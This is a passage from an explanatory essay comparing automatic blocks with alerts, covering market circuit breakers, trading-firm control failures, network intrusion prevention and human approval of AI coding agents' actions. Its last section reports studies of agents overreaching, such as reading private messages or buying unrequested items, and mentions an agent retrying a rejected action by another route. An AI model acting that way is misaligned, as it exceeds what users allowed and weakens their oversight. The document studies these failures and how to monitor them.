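They also changed the first reference price of the day. If nobody traded in the opening auction, the old rule used the midpoint between the best offers to buy and sell, which can be far from any sensible price when few people are trading. For example, if a share closed at $25 and the first offers the next morning are to buy at $20 and sell at $40, the midpoint is $30. A 5% band would then run from $28.50 to $31.50 and rule out a normal trade at $25. Since July 2016, the rule has used the previous close in such cases. The SEC's 2017 memorandum found that pauses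 then became less likely in these shares, though more of them spent long periods with their best offer to buy or sell outside the band.

### The halts of March 2020

The market-wide circuit breaker triggered on only one day before 2020, in October 1997, according to *What is Circuit Breakers?*, a guide by the broker Moomoo. In 2020, as the coronavirus spread, it triggered four times in eight trading days, each time at the 7% level.

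| Date in 2020 | Time of the halt | Fall in the S&P 500 by the close |
|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9.34 am | 7.6% |
| 12 March | 9.35 am | 9.5% |
| 16 March | 9.30 am | 12.0% |
| 18 March | 12.56 pm | 5.2% |

The halts are better judged by whether trading was orderly after the 15 minutes than by whether prices stopped falling. On three of the four days, the index finished below the level that had triggered the halt, but the virus was a real reason for shares to lose value, and a breaker that kept prices up would have done harm. No day reached the 13% level, and a working group of exchanges, brokers and investors concluded in 2021 that the halts had calmed the market without causing harm.

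The halt on 16 March came one second after the opening, so it can't have interrupted a panic on the trading floor. Investors had placed their orders overnight, when a different limit was already in force. HowStuffWorks' *What Causes Stock Market Trading to Halt?* explains that most trading in S&P 500 futures outside normal hours stops after a 5% move, but that a large fund tracking the same index has no such limit and dropped 11% that day. The futures limit kept one price from falling further, and investors who wanted to know what the market was worth looked at the fund instead.

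### China's four days

China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker on 4 January 2016. A 5% move in the CSI 300, an index of large Chinese companies, stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% move closed the market for the day. The index reached both levels on the first day. On 7 January, it fell 5% within about a quarter of an hour of the opening, then reached 7% within a minute or two of trading resuming. The market had been open for less than 15 minutes in total. The regulator suspended the circuit breaker that night.

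The Chinese regulator said the breaker had produced a "magnet effect", meaning that prices moved faster towards the limit as investors tried to sell before trading stopped. This is plausible, because a shareholder who sees a 5% halt and knows that a further 2% fall will close the market until the next day has a strong reason to sell as soon as trading resumes.

But the two levels were so close that the market might well have reached the second without any rush to sell. Suppose that after the first halt, the index moves at random for the rest of the day, with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points and no tendency up or down. The chance that it falls another 2 points at some stage is about 32%. The chance that it falls another 6 points, the gap between the American levels, is about 0.3%. Ordinary movement on a volatile day would therefore make the second halt roughly 100 times as likely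 under the Chinese design.

A ban on share sales by large shareholders was also due to expire on 8 January, which gave smaller investors a reason to sell first. So much happened in those four days that the breaker's effect can't be separated from the rest. They still show that the design was poor, whatever caused the selling.

### Do traders rush towards a limit?

Avanidhar Subrahmanyam had predicted such a rush in *Circuit Breakers and Market Volatility* (1994). In the model, traders who must complete a sale and fear that a halt will prevent it sell earlier, which makes prices more volatile and can make a halt more likely. Hui Chen and colleagues reached a similar result in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (2024), using a model in which investors trade to share risk. Because investors can't sell during a halt, they want to own less as one approaches, so the breaker lowers prices beforehand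 and raises the chance that they reach the threshold.

The evidence from real markets is mixed. David Cho and colleagues (2003) studied the Taiwan Stock Exchange, which limited a share's daily movement to 7%. They found that prices sped up as they approached the upper limit, but found only weak evidence of the same effect near the lower one. This counts against panic as an explanation, since frightened sellers should rush towards the lower limit. David Abad and Roberto Pascual (2007) found no such magnet effect in Spain, where reaching a limit leads to an auction of a few minutes. The working group on March 2020 also found no significant magnet effect as prices approached the 7% level.

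These studies are hard to do well because a price near its limit has usually been moving fast already. If it keeps falling, traders may be rushing to sell before the halt, or the same bad news may still be reaching investors. A good test would compare the same fall with and without a limit, but that comparison is rarely possible.

The length of the block probably explains some of the disagreement. Someone who expects to trade again in five minutes gains little by selling early at a bad price, while someone who may be unable to sell until tomorrow could gain a lot. The Spanish and Taiwanese results and China's experience all fit this pattern, but two studies and one abandoned rule are weak evidence for a general rule about block length. If the pattern holds, a designer can weaken the incentive to rush by keeping the block short and saying in advance when it will end.

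### Limits without pauses at night

The newest American rules separate the price band from the trading pause. The exchanges planned to start overnight trading on 6 December 2026, which ABC News' *US stock markets to launch overnight trading late Sunday* (2026) describes as mostly for overseas investors. In August, the SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Granting Approval of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026) approved temporary price bands from 9 pm to 4 am.

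The overnight band has two reference prices, the official close and the last trade at 7.45 pm. The lower limit is 20% below the lower of the two, and the upper limit is 20% above the higher. For example, if a share closes at $50 and drops to $46 in the evening, it can trade overnight between $36.80 and $60. Unlike the daytime band, the overnight band stays fixed all night.

The exchange that lists a share can decide to halt it, for instance when orders keep arriving outside the band, but reaching the edge of the band doesn't start a pause automatically. A halt lasts for the rest of the night. The SEC reasons that trading can then resume in a later session, when more people are likely to be buying and selling. An automatic five-minute pause at 2 am might well end in an auction with no participants, as some pauses did in August 2015.

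The overnight rules therefore still block a bad price automatically but let a person decide whether to impose the longer halt. The exchanges will report on how the bands perform and then propose a permanent version.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Halts protect the market from a bad price, but they do much less to protect a firm from its own orders. If a faulty program buys small amounts of many stocks, it can lose a lot of money without moving most of their prices far enough to trigger a pause.

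The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) required brokers to check orders before they reach an exchange. The checks must stop orders that would take a customer or the broker past a preset credit or capital limit. They must also catch orders that look like mistakes because of their price or size, or because they repeat earlier ones.

The rule was in force on 1 August 2012, when Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in American shares, lost more than $460 million in a morning. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the loss to an update of the program that sent Knight's orders to exchanges. A technician missed one of eight servers, which still had old code meant to split a customer's order into small pieces and stop once the order was filled. Years earlier, Knight had moved the part that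 counted the filled shares, so the old code no longer stopped when it should.

At about 8 am, an internal system began sending a group of staff emails that named the program and described an error. It had sent 97 by the time the market opened at 9.30. Knight hadn't designed the emails as alerts, staff generally didn't read messages of this type when they came in, and nobody acted on them. Staff had about an hour and a half to react, which is far longer than people have in air defence.

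After the market opened, 212 ordinary customer orders set off more than 4 million trades in 154 companies' shares. In 45 minutes, Knight bought about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and sold short about $3.15 billion, meaning it sold shares it didn't own and would have to buy later. Senior staff saw a large position building up in an internal account, but their screen didn't show the account's limit or sound an alarm, and it became inaccurate when trading was heavy.

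That account had a $2 million limit, but Knight hadn't connected it to anything that could stop an order. The unwanted positions grew by about $2.5 million a second on average, so an automatic $2 million limit would have triggered within a second. That limit might also have stopped legitimate business, because the account held several kinds of position. But even a $100 million limit would have triggered after about 40 seconds and prevented more than 98% of the build-up.

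Instead, the staff tried to find the fault while the program kept trading. They suspected the new code and removed it from the seven servers where it was working correctly, which left the old code active on all eight and made the problem worse. It was a reasonable guess from people under great pressure, and if the program had already been off, they would have had time to find out that it was wrong.

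The SEC found that Knight had no clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market. An unexplained position worth hundreds of millions of dollars is reason enough to disconnect, even if no one knows what has gone wrong. Knight paid a $12 million penalty, according to NYU's record of the case, *Knight Capital Americas LLC*. It already had automatic shutdowns for some of its trading strategies, but not for the program that failed.

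### Citigroup's 711 warnings

Citigroup's London business had limits that could stop an order. The *Final Notice* (2024) from Britain's Financial Conduct Authority describes what they did on 2 May 2022. A trader who wanted to sell a basket of European shares worth $58 million typed 58 million into the field for the number of units instead of the field for the value. This created a basket of 349 orders worth $444 billion.

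The trader checked one field on the screen to confirm the size. The field was supposed to show the number of units multiplied by the index price, but the price feed was down and the system used a price of −1. The field therefore showed −58,000,000, the number the trader expected to see for a sale.

A box then appeared with 711 warnings, only 18 of them visible without scrolling. The *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority, the Bank of England's supervisory arm, says that 65 came from hard limits, which the trader couldn't override, and the rest from soft limits. The box had two buttons, one to cancel everything and one to override all the soft warnings at once. The trader overrode them without scrolling down, then clicked "OK" on a second box showing the remaining total of about $196 billion.

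| Stage | Orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Mistaken basket | 349 | $444 billion |
| Cancelled by hard limits | 58 | $248 billion |
| Rejected by the trading system | 7 | $7 billion |
| Suspended automatically during trading | 242 | $163 billion |
| Still active when the trader cancelled | 42 | $24.6 billion |

Automatic checks stopped about 94% of the basket by value, and the soft limits stopped none of it. Citigroup still sold $1.4 billion of shares, 24 times what the trader had intended, and lost $48 million. An index of European shares fell just over 4% within five minutes of the first sales.

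The damage was far smaller than if all the orders had gone to the exchanges at once, because the trader had chosen a program that splits each order into small pieces and spreads them over the day. This left time for other checks to work, some of which suspended a share's orders after a large price move or when orders went out too quickly. The price check was weaker than it should have been, because Citigroup had relaxed it from 5% to 15% during the market turmoil of March 2020 and never reviewed the change.

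People could have stopped the sales during those minutes as well. The team that normally watched these orders was on leave, and its stand-ins didn't act on 284 alerts about unusually large orders while they phoned other desks and read the news to find out why the market was falling. A second team's software had filtered out 226 of 234 suspension alerts, and that team's email arrived 20 minutes after the trader cancelled the basket. The trader was the one who found the mistake, after noticing an unexpected position on a risk screen 11 minutes into the incident. Cancelling everything took three more minutes and several attempts.

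### Where to put the hard limit

The London desk had no hard limit on the total value of a basket, although Citigroup's New York desk had used one since 2013. The FCA found that such a limit would have cancelled the whole basket before any of it reached the market. Eleven days after the incident, Citigroup added one at $4 billion. It also cut the hard limit on each order from $2 billion to $250 million and returned the price check to 5%.

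The cost model easily justifies a hard limit on orders this large. Suppose that wrongly blocking a genuine basket of more than $4 billion costs $2,000, for the time it takes to call a manager and split the basket, and that allowing a mistaken one loses $48 million. Blocking is better than allowing if more than about one in 24,000 such baskets is a mistake. On a desk where the trader wanted to sell $58 million, the share of mistakes among baskets that large is surely much higher.

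A $4 billion limit won't catch smaller errors, though. If the trader had typed one zero too many, the basket would have been worth $580 million, and the new limit would have let it through. Lowering the limit to $500 million would catch that mistake but also block more genuine trades. As the limit falls, wrong blocks eventually become so common that asking a person is better. Citigroup's soft limit for baskets was $100 million, which is a sensible size at which to ask.

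However, the question went to the wrong person and was badly presented. The trader already believed that the basket was worth $58 million and had just seen a figure that seemed to confirm it. The one warning about the basket's total value was that the system couldn't determine it for lack of market data. People become used to dismissing warnings, and even an attentive trader would have had trouble finding the important line among 711. A hold that sent a colleague one sentence, such as "this basket is worth $444 billion", would have had a much better chance of catching the error.

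Knight and Citigroup are not a fair sample of how well people respond to warnings, because regulators publish notices about major failures but not about the times a trader reads a soft warning and corrects the order. The two cases are better evidence about hard limits, since the regulators described which orders each control stopped and what a missing control would have done.

### When many blocks trigger at once

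A single five-minute pause does very little harm if the price was right, because everyone knows roughly when trading will resume. Exchanges can therefore accept dozens of pauses a day without asking anyone whether each is justified. A pause also takes pressure off the people involved, which would have helped Knight's engineers.

A block does more harm when other people's work depends on what it stops. If a fund holds 100 different shares, and each independently has a 2% chance of being paused at a given moment, the chance that at least one is paused is 87%. One missing price is usually a small problem for a market maker, who can estimate it from the prices of similar companies. But in a crash, many shares are paused at once, so the fund may lose a third of its prices at the same time as the similar companies lose theirs.

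Setting the band for each share separately doesn't solve this problem. A 5% band might suit every share on an ordinary day but still trigger a thousand halts on a bad one, and each halt removes information that traders need to end the others. The market-wide breaker avoids this by stopping all trading at once and restarting it under one set of rules, but it also halts shares whose prices were reasonable.

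Longer halts help when an auction has too few buyers, so the exchanges now extend a halt if orders don't balance. But extensions make the reopening time less certain, which gives traders more reason to sell before a halt begins.

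## When do network defences drop traffic instead of raising an alert?

Network administrators run thousands of detection rules and decide for each one whether it may drop traffic or only raise an alert, whereas an exchange applies one rule for halting trading to thousands of shares.

### Watching a copy or sitting in the path

An intrusion detection system normally inspects a copy of the traffic, which a switch or a tap on the cable sends to a sensor. By the time the sensor recognises an attack, the original packet has usually reached its destination. An intrusion prevention system sits in the traffic's path, so it can stop a packet by not forwarding it.

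Scarfone and Mell (2007) explain in *Guide to Intrusion Detection and Prevention Systems (IDPS)* that an overloaded sensor in the path of network traffic can slow or interrupt the network, while one that works on a copy of the traffic may miss some attacks.

Both systems rely mainly on signatures and anomalies. A signature is a pattern from a known attack, such as an email attachment called "freepics.exe". Signatures produce few errors on simple, familiar attacks, but an attacker can evade this one by renaming the file "freepics2.exe". Anomaly detection builds a profile of normal activity over days or weeks and flags departures from it. It can catch new attacks, but it may also flag a large monthly file transfer. If the profile updates itself, an attacker can increase malicious traffic so slowly that it becomes part of the profile. Administrators also find it hard to work out what triggered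 an anomaly alert, so signatures are usually better suited to automatic blocking.

| Response | What the system does | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | Notifies an administrator while the traffic continues | The attack may finish first |
| Reset | Sends both ends a message to close the connection | Often arrives too late |
| Drop | Doesn't forward the packet or connection | Loses harmless traffic if the verdict is wrong |
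| Temporary block | Refuses all traffic from an address for a set time | Other people may use the same address |
| Quarantine | Isolates a computer or a file | May disable a working computer |

A sensor that inspects a copy of the traffic can send a reset, but only for traffic that uses TCP, a protocol that sets up a connection before it carries data. The sensor can also instruct a firewall to block an address. Only a system in the traffic's path can drop the suspicious packet itself.

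### How administrators grant the power to block

Administrators can usually choose a response for each type of alert, according to *Intrusion Detection and Prevention Systems* (2007), a summary of Scarfone and Mell's guide from NIST, the US standards agency. Scarfone and Mell recommend starting with a few sensors and keeping blocking switched off, because a new installation is likely to produce many false positives. Some products have a simulation mode that records every block they would have made. Administrators can use these records to correct rules that flag harmless traffic, or exempt that traffic, then switch on blocking for the rules that performed well.

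A laboratory test can't replace a trial on the live network. Network Computing's *NIP Attacks in the Bud* (2003) describes tests of two early intrusion prevention devices at Syracuse University. On artificial traffic, the devices caught every attack and raised no false alarms. On the live network, they raised many false alarms. One device flagged ordinary encrypted email because it didn't recognise the command that starts the encryption. It also mistook a time server for an attacker scanning the network. After tuning the devices, the testers switched on blocking only for alerts that were very unlikely to be wrong, mostly those for familiar attacks on web servers.

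The NIST guide is old but has no official successor. NIST published a draft revision in 2012 and never finished it, according to the agency's record for Scarfone and Mell. By 2022, NIST considered the comments on that draft no longer applicable to current technology and threats.

*Intrusion Prevention System Signature Management Theory* (Levine, 2019) still recommends a trial period for each new signature. It also recommends making changes at fixed times, so that engineers can quickly connect a fault with the rule that caused it and remove the rule. In Levine's example, a signature becomes available three days after a flaw is announced and starts blocking two days later, after an evaluation. Three weeks after that, 90% of the computers have a patch and the administrators retire the signature.

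Cloudflare carries and filters traffic for many websites, and its web application firewall inspects requests to those sites. According to Cloudflare's *WAF changelog overview*, a new firewall rule normally only logs matching requests for a week, then switches to its intended action, such as blocking. Customers can use that week to look for false positives in their own traffic, and they can override the default.

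Cloudflare disables some new rules after a logging period instead of letting them block traffic. Its *WAF Release* (2026) for 7 April lists three versions of a new rule against attempts to run commands on a server. One checked the web address in a request, one the header and one the body. After the logging period, Cloudflare set the web address version to block and disabled the other two. Cloudflare can also disable a rule that is already blocking traffic. Its *WAF Release* (2026) for 10 February disabled one that had been blocking visitors flagged as posing as Google's web crawler.

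A week of logging across Cloudflare's customers covers a lot of traffic, but it can easily miss something unusual at one customer. A job that a company runs once a month has only about a 23% chance of falling within a given week.

The results of a trial are also easy to misread, because a rule that wastes analysts' time with useless alerts may still be a good rule for blocking. In *Ruling the Unruly*, Teuwen and Zambon (2025) examined about 30 million alerts from two organisations over 390 days, during which the security company monitoring them reported 42 incidents. The company counted an incident only if at least one step of an attack had succeeded. Its analysts therefore treated an alert about a failed attack as noise, although dropping that traffic would have been correct. Teuwen and Zambon cite earlier research in which about a quarter of alerts came from failed attacks and almost half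 from harmless activity.

The same study found that a small minority of rules produced most of the alerts and that the vast majority never triggered. Reviewing rules one by one is therefore practical, because an administrator can start with the few that produce the most alerts.

### One rule from alert to block

Suppose an online shop's network carries five million connections a day (the security company in that study had between one and ten million). The shop has a new rule against an attack on its web server and runs it in alert-only mode for 14 days. The rule flags 160 of the 70 million connections. Analysts find that 20 were attacks and 140 were harmless.

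The false positive rate is two in a million connections, but only one alert in eight is correct. Of the 140 false positives, 133 came from the shop's own vulnerability scanner, a program that imitates attacks to find weaknesses. Once the administrators exempt the scanner, seven false positives remain, which is one in ten million connections, or one every two days.

Suppose one attack a year would succeed and cost the shop $100,000 if nobody intervened. An analyst responding to an alert would prevent half of that loss on average. A wrong block costs $5, because most customers reload the page and a few give up. The shop also expects a change to its own software to make ordinary orders match the rule about once a year. Staff would take two hours to find the cause, and the shop would lose $20,000 in business each hour.

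| Expected cost per year | Alert only | Block |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attack | $50,000 | $0 |
| Single wrong blocks | $0 | $900 |
| One two-hour outage | $0 | $40,000 |
| Total | $50,000 | $40,900 |

Blocking is slightly cheaper, and nearly all of its cost comes from the outage. Blocking stops being worthwhile above about 1.2 outages a year. But if staff could remove the rule within 15 minutes, an outage would cost $5,000 and blocking would remain cheaper with up to nine outages a year. The shop would gain far more from a quick way to undo the rule than from eliminating the last seven false positives.

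The trial can't be used to estimate how often outages will happen, because the software change that would cause one hasn't been made yet. One precaution is to return the rule to alert-only mode automatically if it suddenly blocks, say, 50 connections in a minute. But an attacker could then switch off the blocking by sending 50 obvious attacks.

Published false positive rates also need to be converted into daily counts. *Effective Pivot Attack Detection via System and Network Information* (2026) describes Stitch, a detector for attackers who use one compromised computer to reach others. In 32 days on a public web server, Stitch raised 38 alerts, a false positive rate of 0.006%. An administrator can easily check about one alert a day. At the same rate, the shop's five million connections would produce 300 false positives a day, too many to block without a very good reason.

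### McAfee's mistaken verdict

On 21 April 2010, the antivirus company McAfee sent its customers an update that mistook svchost.exe, a file that Windows needs to run many of its basic services, for a virus. On computers with a common version of Windows XP, the antivirus program quarantined the file. Many of these computers then restarted repeatedly or lost their network connection.

The program worked as designed when it isolated a file that matched a signature, but the signature was wrong. McAfee released a corrected update within hours, but the block had cut many computers off from the network, so they couldn't download it and technicians had to repair them by hand.

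McAfee said a change to its testing process had let the faulty update through. A test on one ordinary computer with that version of Windows would probably have revealed the problem. Sending the update to 1% of customers first would also have limited the damage, but it would have left the other 99% exposed to new viruses for a little longer. A hard limit could also prevent the program from quarantining an essential system file without a person's approval, although real viruses do sometimes infect such files.

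### Cloudflare's faults in the path

A component in the traffic's path can also stop traffic without judging it harmful. Cloudflare's chief executive called the company's outage on 18 November 2025 its worst since 2019. Prince (2025), in *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025*, traces the outage to a file used by the company's bot filter, which scores each request on whether it comes from a person or a program.

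Cloudflare refreshed the file every few minutes to keep up with new bots. After a change to database permissions, the query that built the file returned duplicate entries. The file normally listed about 60 features of a request, but the duplicates pushed it past the software's limit of 200. Cloudflare's newer proxy (the software that passes requests on to websites) then crashed and returned error pages. The errors began at 11.28, and most traffic was flowing again by 14.30.

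On the older proxy, the same faulty file didn't cause a crash but gave every request a bot score of zero, so customers who had chosen to block bots also blocked large numbers of people. Customers whose rules didn't use bot scores noticed nothing. A separate value for "no score available" would have let the others decide in advance what to do with such requests.

The engineers were slow to find the cause partly because the system kept recovering. Only part of the database had received the change, so good and bad files alternated for a while. The company's status page, which runs on separate equipment, also went down by coincidence, and staff suspected an attack.

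The second outage, on 5 December, began when Cloudflare engineers tried to protect customers from a serious flaw in React, a popular tool for building websites (Cloudflare, 2025). They were increasing how much of each request the firewall could inspect, but an internal tool for testing new firewall rules couldn't handle the larger size, so they turned it off. That second change reached the whole network within seconds and exposed an old bug in the older proxy. Affected websites, which accounted for 28% of Cloudflare's web traffic, returned errors for about 25 minutes.

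The test rules weren't supposed to affect customers, but the software that ran them was in the path of the traffic, and an error in handling their results stopped it. Running a rule in alert-only mode keeps its wrong verdicts from blocking traffic, but a software fault still can. Neither can stop traffic if the sensor works on a copy of it.

A trial on real traffic can reveal a bad rule, but it might not have caught either of Cloudflare's faults, which came from changes to a database and a test tool. Such faults need a different remedy. In *Code Orange* (2025), Cloudflare planned to introduce such configuration changes in stages, as it already did with new software, and to reverse them automatically if errors rose. It acknowledged that changes rarely need to take effect worldwide within seconds.

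### Failing open and failing closed

Cloudflare also concluded that its bot filter should have let traffic through when it failed. After the December outage, it planned to respond to damaged settings by returning to a known good version or letting traffic pass without a score. Some services would let customers choose whether to fail open or fail closed.

In the shop example, failing open looks like the easy choice. Failing closed costs $20,000 an hour. If the shop runs without the rule instead, its expected loss averages about $11 an hour, assuming one successful attack a year.

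But an attacker who can crash the filter can choose when to do it, so an attack is more likely while the filter is down than in an average hour. Scarfone and Mell warn that attackers may crash a sensor by flooding it or sending it unusual packets. Suppose the filter is down for an hour, and q is the chance that someone crashed it as part of an attack that will succeed if the filter fails open. Failing open then costs q × $100,000 on average, and failing closed is cheaper when q is above 20%. For an ordinary shop, most crashes are probably accidents, while a bank might have good reason to suspect an attack.

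Whether a component should fail open or closed also depends on what it does. During the November outage, Cloudflare's login service, Access, failed closed. Existing sessions continued, but most people who tried to log in got an error page. That was inconvenient, but failing open could have let strangers into private systems. A bot filter is only one of several protections, so a website can usually do without it for an hour.

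Failing closed can keep out the people who need to make repairs. Many customers couldn't log in to Cloudflare's dashboard to change their settings that day, because the login page depended on another Cloudflare service that had stopped working. In both outages, Cloudflare's security controls delayed staff trying to fix the network. A system that fails closed therefore needs an emergency way in that doesn't depend on the failed component.

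Overload requires a similar decision. In Levine's illustration, one signature takes half a millisecond to check an encrypted connection, and 2,500 such connections arrive each minute. The signature therefore uses 1.25 seconds of computing time per minute, so 48 like it would fully occupy one processor. Beyond that point, traffic has to wait, pass without a full inspection or be lost. Scarfone and Mell recommend sensors that detect overload and either inspect some traffic less thoroughly or drop the least important traffic. Levine also describes a bypass mode, in which the device forwards everything without inspection.

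### How quickly attacks arrive

A week in alert-only mode is acceptable only if blocking the attack can wait. On 25 January 2003, the Slammer worm began spreading between servers that ran Microsoft's database software. David Moore and colleagues found that the number of infected machines at first doubled every 8.5 seconds. The worm reached over 90% of vulnerable machines within ten minutes and eventually infected at least 75,000.

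Nobody could have reviewed the Slammer worm's traffic packet by packet. The whole worm fitted into a single packet sent over UDP, a protocol that doesn't set up a connection first, so there was no connection to reset. Administrators could stop it by dropping all traffic to the port (a numbered entry point on a computer) that the worm used. This did little harm because few outsiders had a legitimate reason to contact a company's database through that port. Servers with a patch that Microsoft had released six months before the outbreak were immune.

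Most intruders spread more slowly than a worm because they have to look around one machine before moving to the next. A 2026 threat report from the security company CrowdStrike put the average time between a criminal's first access and the move to a second machine at 29 minutes in 2025, and the fastest at 27 seconds. In the earlier queueing example, an alert waited 27 minutes for a reviewer who was busy 90% of the time, and the review took another three. By then, the average intruder would already have reached a second machine. A less busy reviewer could stop many of these intrusions, but not the fastest, because the review alone takes three minutes.

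Attackers also start trying to exploit new flaws within days. On 17 November 2026, the maintainers of Java, a widely used programming language, disclosed a flaw known as Java4Shell that could let attackers take over some servers without a password. In *Java4Shell Exploitation Attempts Begin as Vendors Rush Out Advisories*, Kovacs (2026) reported attempts to exploit it two days later, though none was confirmed to have succeeded. A normal week of only logging traffic would have ended after those first attempts.

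Cloudflare and CrowdSec made different choices about whether to block malformed Base64 by default. Base64 is a common way of writing data as text. On 18 November, Cloudflare (2026) released six rules outside its weekly schedule to detect malformed Base64, but set them to log by default. Releasebot's *Application Security Updates & Release Notes* (2026), which reproduces Cloudflare's release notes, gives the risk of false positives as the reason. Harmless software can also produce slightly malformed Base64. CrowdSec's *Java4Shell virtual patch* (2026) offered a free rule to block such text until administrators could update Java.

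As of 30 November, CrowdSec's *Java4Shell (CVE-2026-114938)* (2026) still reported no mass exploitation and described the flaw as much harder to use than it first appeared. Cloudflare's caution therefore seems to have done little harm, but nobody could have been sure of that on the first day. A customer with an exposed Java server and few users who send Base64 would have had good reason to switch to blocking immediately.

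Cloudflare sometimes lets new rules block traffic while it is still testing them. Its rules against serious flaws in PHP, a programming language for websites, were already blocking in late October. The company revised them three times within a week, using reports from researchers in a contest, and left the blocking on throughout. Urgent rules can be tested this way if someone is ready to correct them quickly.

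### Provoking a block on purpose

An attacker can use temporary blocks to cut off legitimate traffic. Suppose a sensor blocks all traffic from an address for an hour after detecting an attack from it. With UDP, a sender can put a false source address on a packet, so an attacker can send one packet that contains a well-known attack and appears to come from the company's main supplier. The sensor then blocks the supplier. If the attacker repeats this every hour, 24 packets a day are enough to keep the supplier out.

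Faking the supplier's address is much harder with TCP, because the two computers exchange messages before any data flows, and the replies go to the supplier instead of the attacker. But TCP doesn't help if the attacker shares an address with other people. An office, a university or a mobile network may put thousands of users behind one address, and one of them can get everyone else blocked by sending a genuine attack. Scarfone and Mell note that addresses are often a misleading guide to who is at the other end of a connection.

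Attackers can also make a victim's traffic match a rule. If a firewall drops any web page that contains a certain string of attack code, someone can post that string as a comment under a popular article, and the firewall will drop the article for every reader. The verdict may be technically correct, since the string is on the page, but the readers have done nothing wrong.

Administrators can limit the damage by dropping the suspicious packet without blocking its supposed sender. A forged packet then doesn't cut off the supplier's legitimate traffic. If they need to block addresses, they can require a completed TCP connection first, keep the blocks short and exempt essential partners. They should still inspect traffic from exempt addresses, because an attacker who breaks into the supplier's network could send real attacks from the supplier's address.

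## How reliable is the person who receives the alert?

A network rule in alert-only mode protects nothing unless someone reads the alert and acts on it, and holding a command for approval makes it no safer if the approver doesn't look at it. The cost model accounts for this with m, the share of harmful actions that the reviewer approves. In the second worked case, where a wrong block costs 1,000, holding an action is better than allowing it only if the reviewer catches at least 18% of the harmful ones, which looks like an easy standard to meet.

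### One dangerous command among many

For the experiment it published in August 2026, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. The testers approved or rejected an agent's actions during a coding study in a test environment. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only the text on the screen changed, so approving the command did no harm. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour mattered.

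Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected the command. Anthropic's automated reviewer, a classifier, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Testers caught 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked but only 5% of those it missed, so having a tester review the commands it allowed would have raised the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%.

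The share of dangerous commands that the testers rejected also fell during a session, from about 17% early on to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat.

The 13.6% figure may not apply to human review in general. The testers weren't working on their own code, so a careless approval put nothing of theirs at risk. The title of *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* suggests that motivation matters in this kind of task. But people who know someone is evaluating them may take more care than usual.

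Anthropic was also comparing its own product with the practice it wanted to replace, and its published results don't include how many harmless commands the testers and the classifier each rejected in the experiment. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) accepted on his blog that constant confirmation prompts make people careless, but noted that the classifier still missed 11% of the commands. He asked for more independent confirmation of the company's claims about resisting attacks.

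The testers' prompts were also unfiltered, so they had no warning like the one a reviewer gets when a monitor flags an action. This difference may matter less than it seems, because only 2% of the flags in the earlier example were correct. That reviewer would see about one harmful action in 50, roughly the same rate as one dangerous command in a session of 50 prompts.

Data from real use are consistent with the experiment. Anthropic examined sessions that its safety systems had already marked for review. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of the sessions that used the classifier. However, users choose their own mode, and those who approve by hand may be doing riskier work.

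People did much better in an independent experiment. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked people from outside the software industry to supervise an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond the assigned task, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. The 34 participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the actions that went beyond the task, spending about eight seconds on each decision.

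Yan's prompts described each action in plain language, the session was short, and more than a third of the actions were out of bounds. Some of the approvals probably weren't mistakes. Thirty of the 34 participants let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, which many travellers would welcome, but only seven let it announce publicly that they were away.

The miss rates from the two experiments differ enough to change the decision. In the second worked case, the loss from allowing an action is 200. The loss from holding it is 117 with the miss rate from Yan's experiment and 209 with the one from Anthropic's, so holding is the better choice only with the first rate.

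### Prompts and plans

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. When the agent instead presents a plan for the work, according to Anthropic, they reject 39%.

A 97% approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99.99% of commands if one in 10,000 were harmful. Users' settings are better evidence that people tire of prompts. As of June 2026, about half of the active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without asking, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks off.

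Users can also judge a plan more easily than a command. They know what they wanted, and a plan describes what the agent intends to do about it. A command shows how the agent will carry out one step, often in a form that takes effort to decode. Plans are probably wrong far more often than commands are dangerous, and rejecting a bad plan early saves work later.

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of these, 65% said they step in when the agent misunderstands the task or heads in the wrong direction, and 51% when it changes more than they asked for. Only 34% named risky or destructive commands as a reason to step in.

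Developers who carefully reviewed an agent's code weren't much more careful about approving its actions. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without a close look, compared with 67% of other developers. Developers who knew of a security incident were more likely to approve actions without a close look. This may be because heavy users both hear of more incidents and approve more prompts, but the difference remained when Wu and colleagues adjusted for how much people used agents.

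A designer could therefore ask people about goals and scope, and leave the individual commands to software. For the old branches, the agent might ask, "Shall I delete these 14 branches from the shared server, including three that colleagues created?" The user can answer that more easily than a prompt showing a search pattern. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, a study based on interviews and a survey of software practitioners, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) recommend letting users reject a whole approach as well as a single action. Otherwise, an agent whose command is rejected may try the same thing another way.

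However, the 39% doesn't show that people would notice a dangerous plan, because Anthropic didn't plant any. An agent can also depart from a plan after the user approves it.

Deciding in advance works less well when the question is abstract. In another part of Yan's experiment, participants set standing rules for four categories, such as spending money or deleting things. They chose "ask me" for 114 of the 140 rules, then approved two thirds of the out-of-bounds actions they were asked about. This group blocked less than people who were asked to approve each action individually. Users can judge a plan that lists specific files and amounts, but when they set a general rule about "deleting things", they mostly postpone the decision.

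### Why people miss rare harms

Psychologists have studied three effects that could explain the result with the testers.

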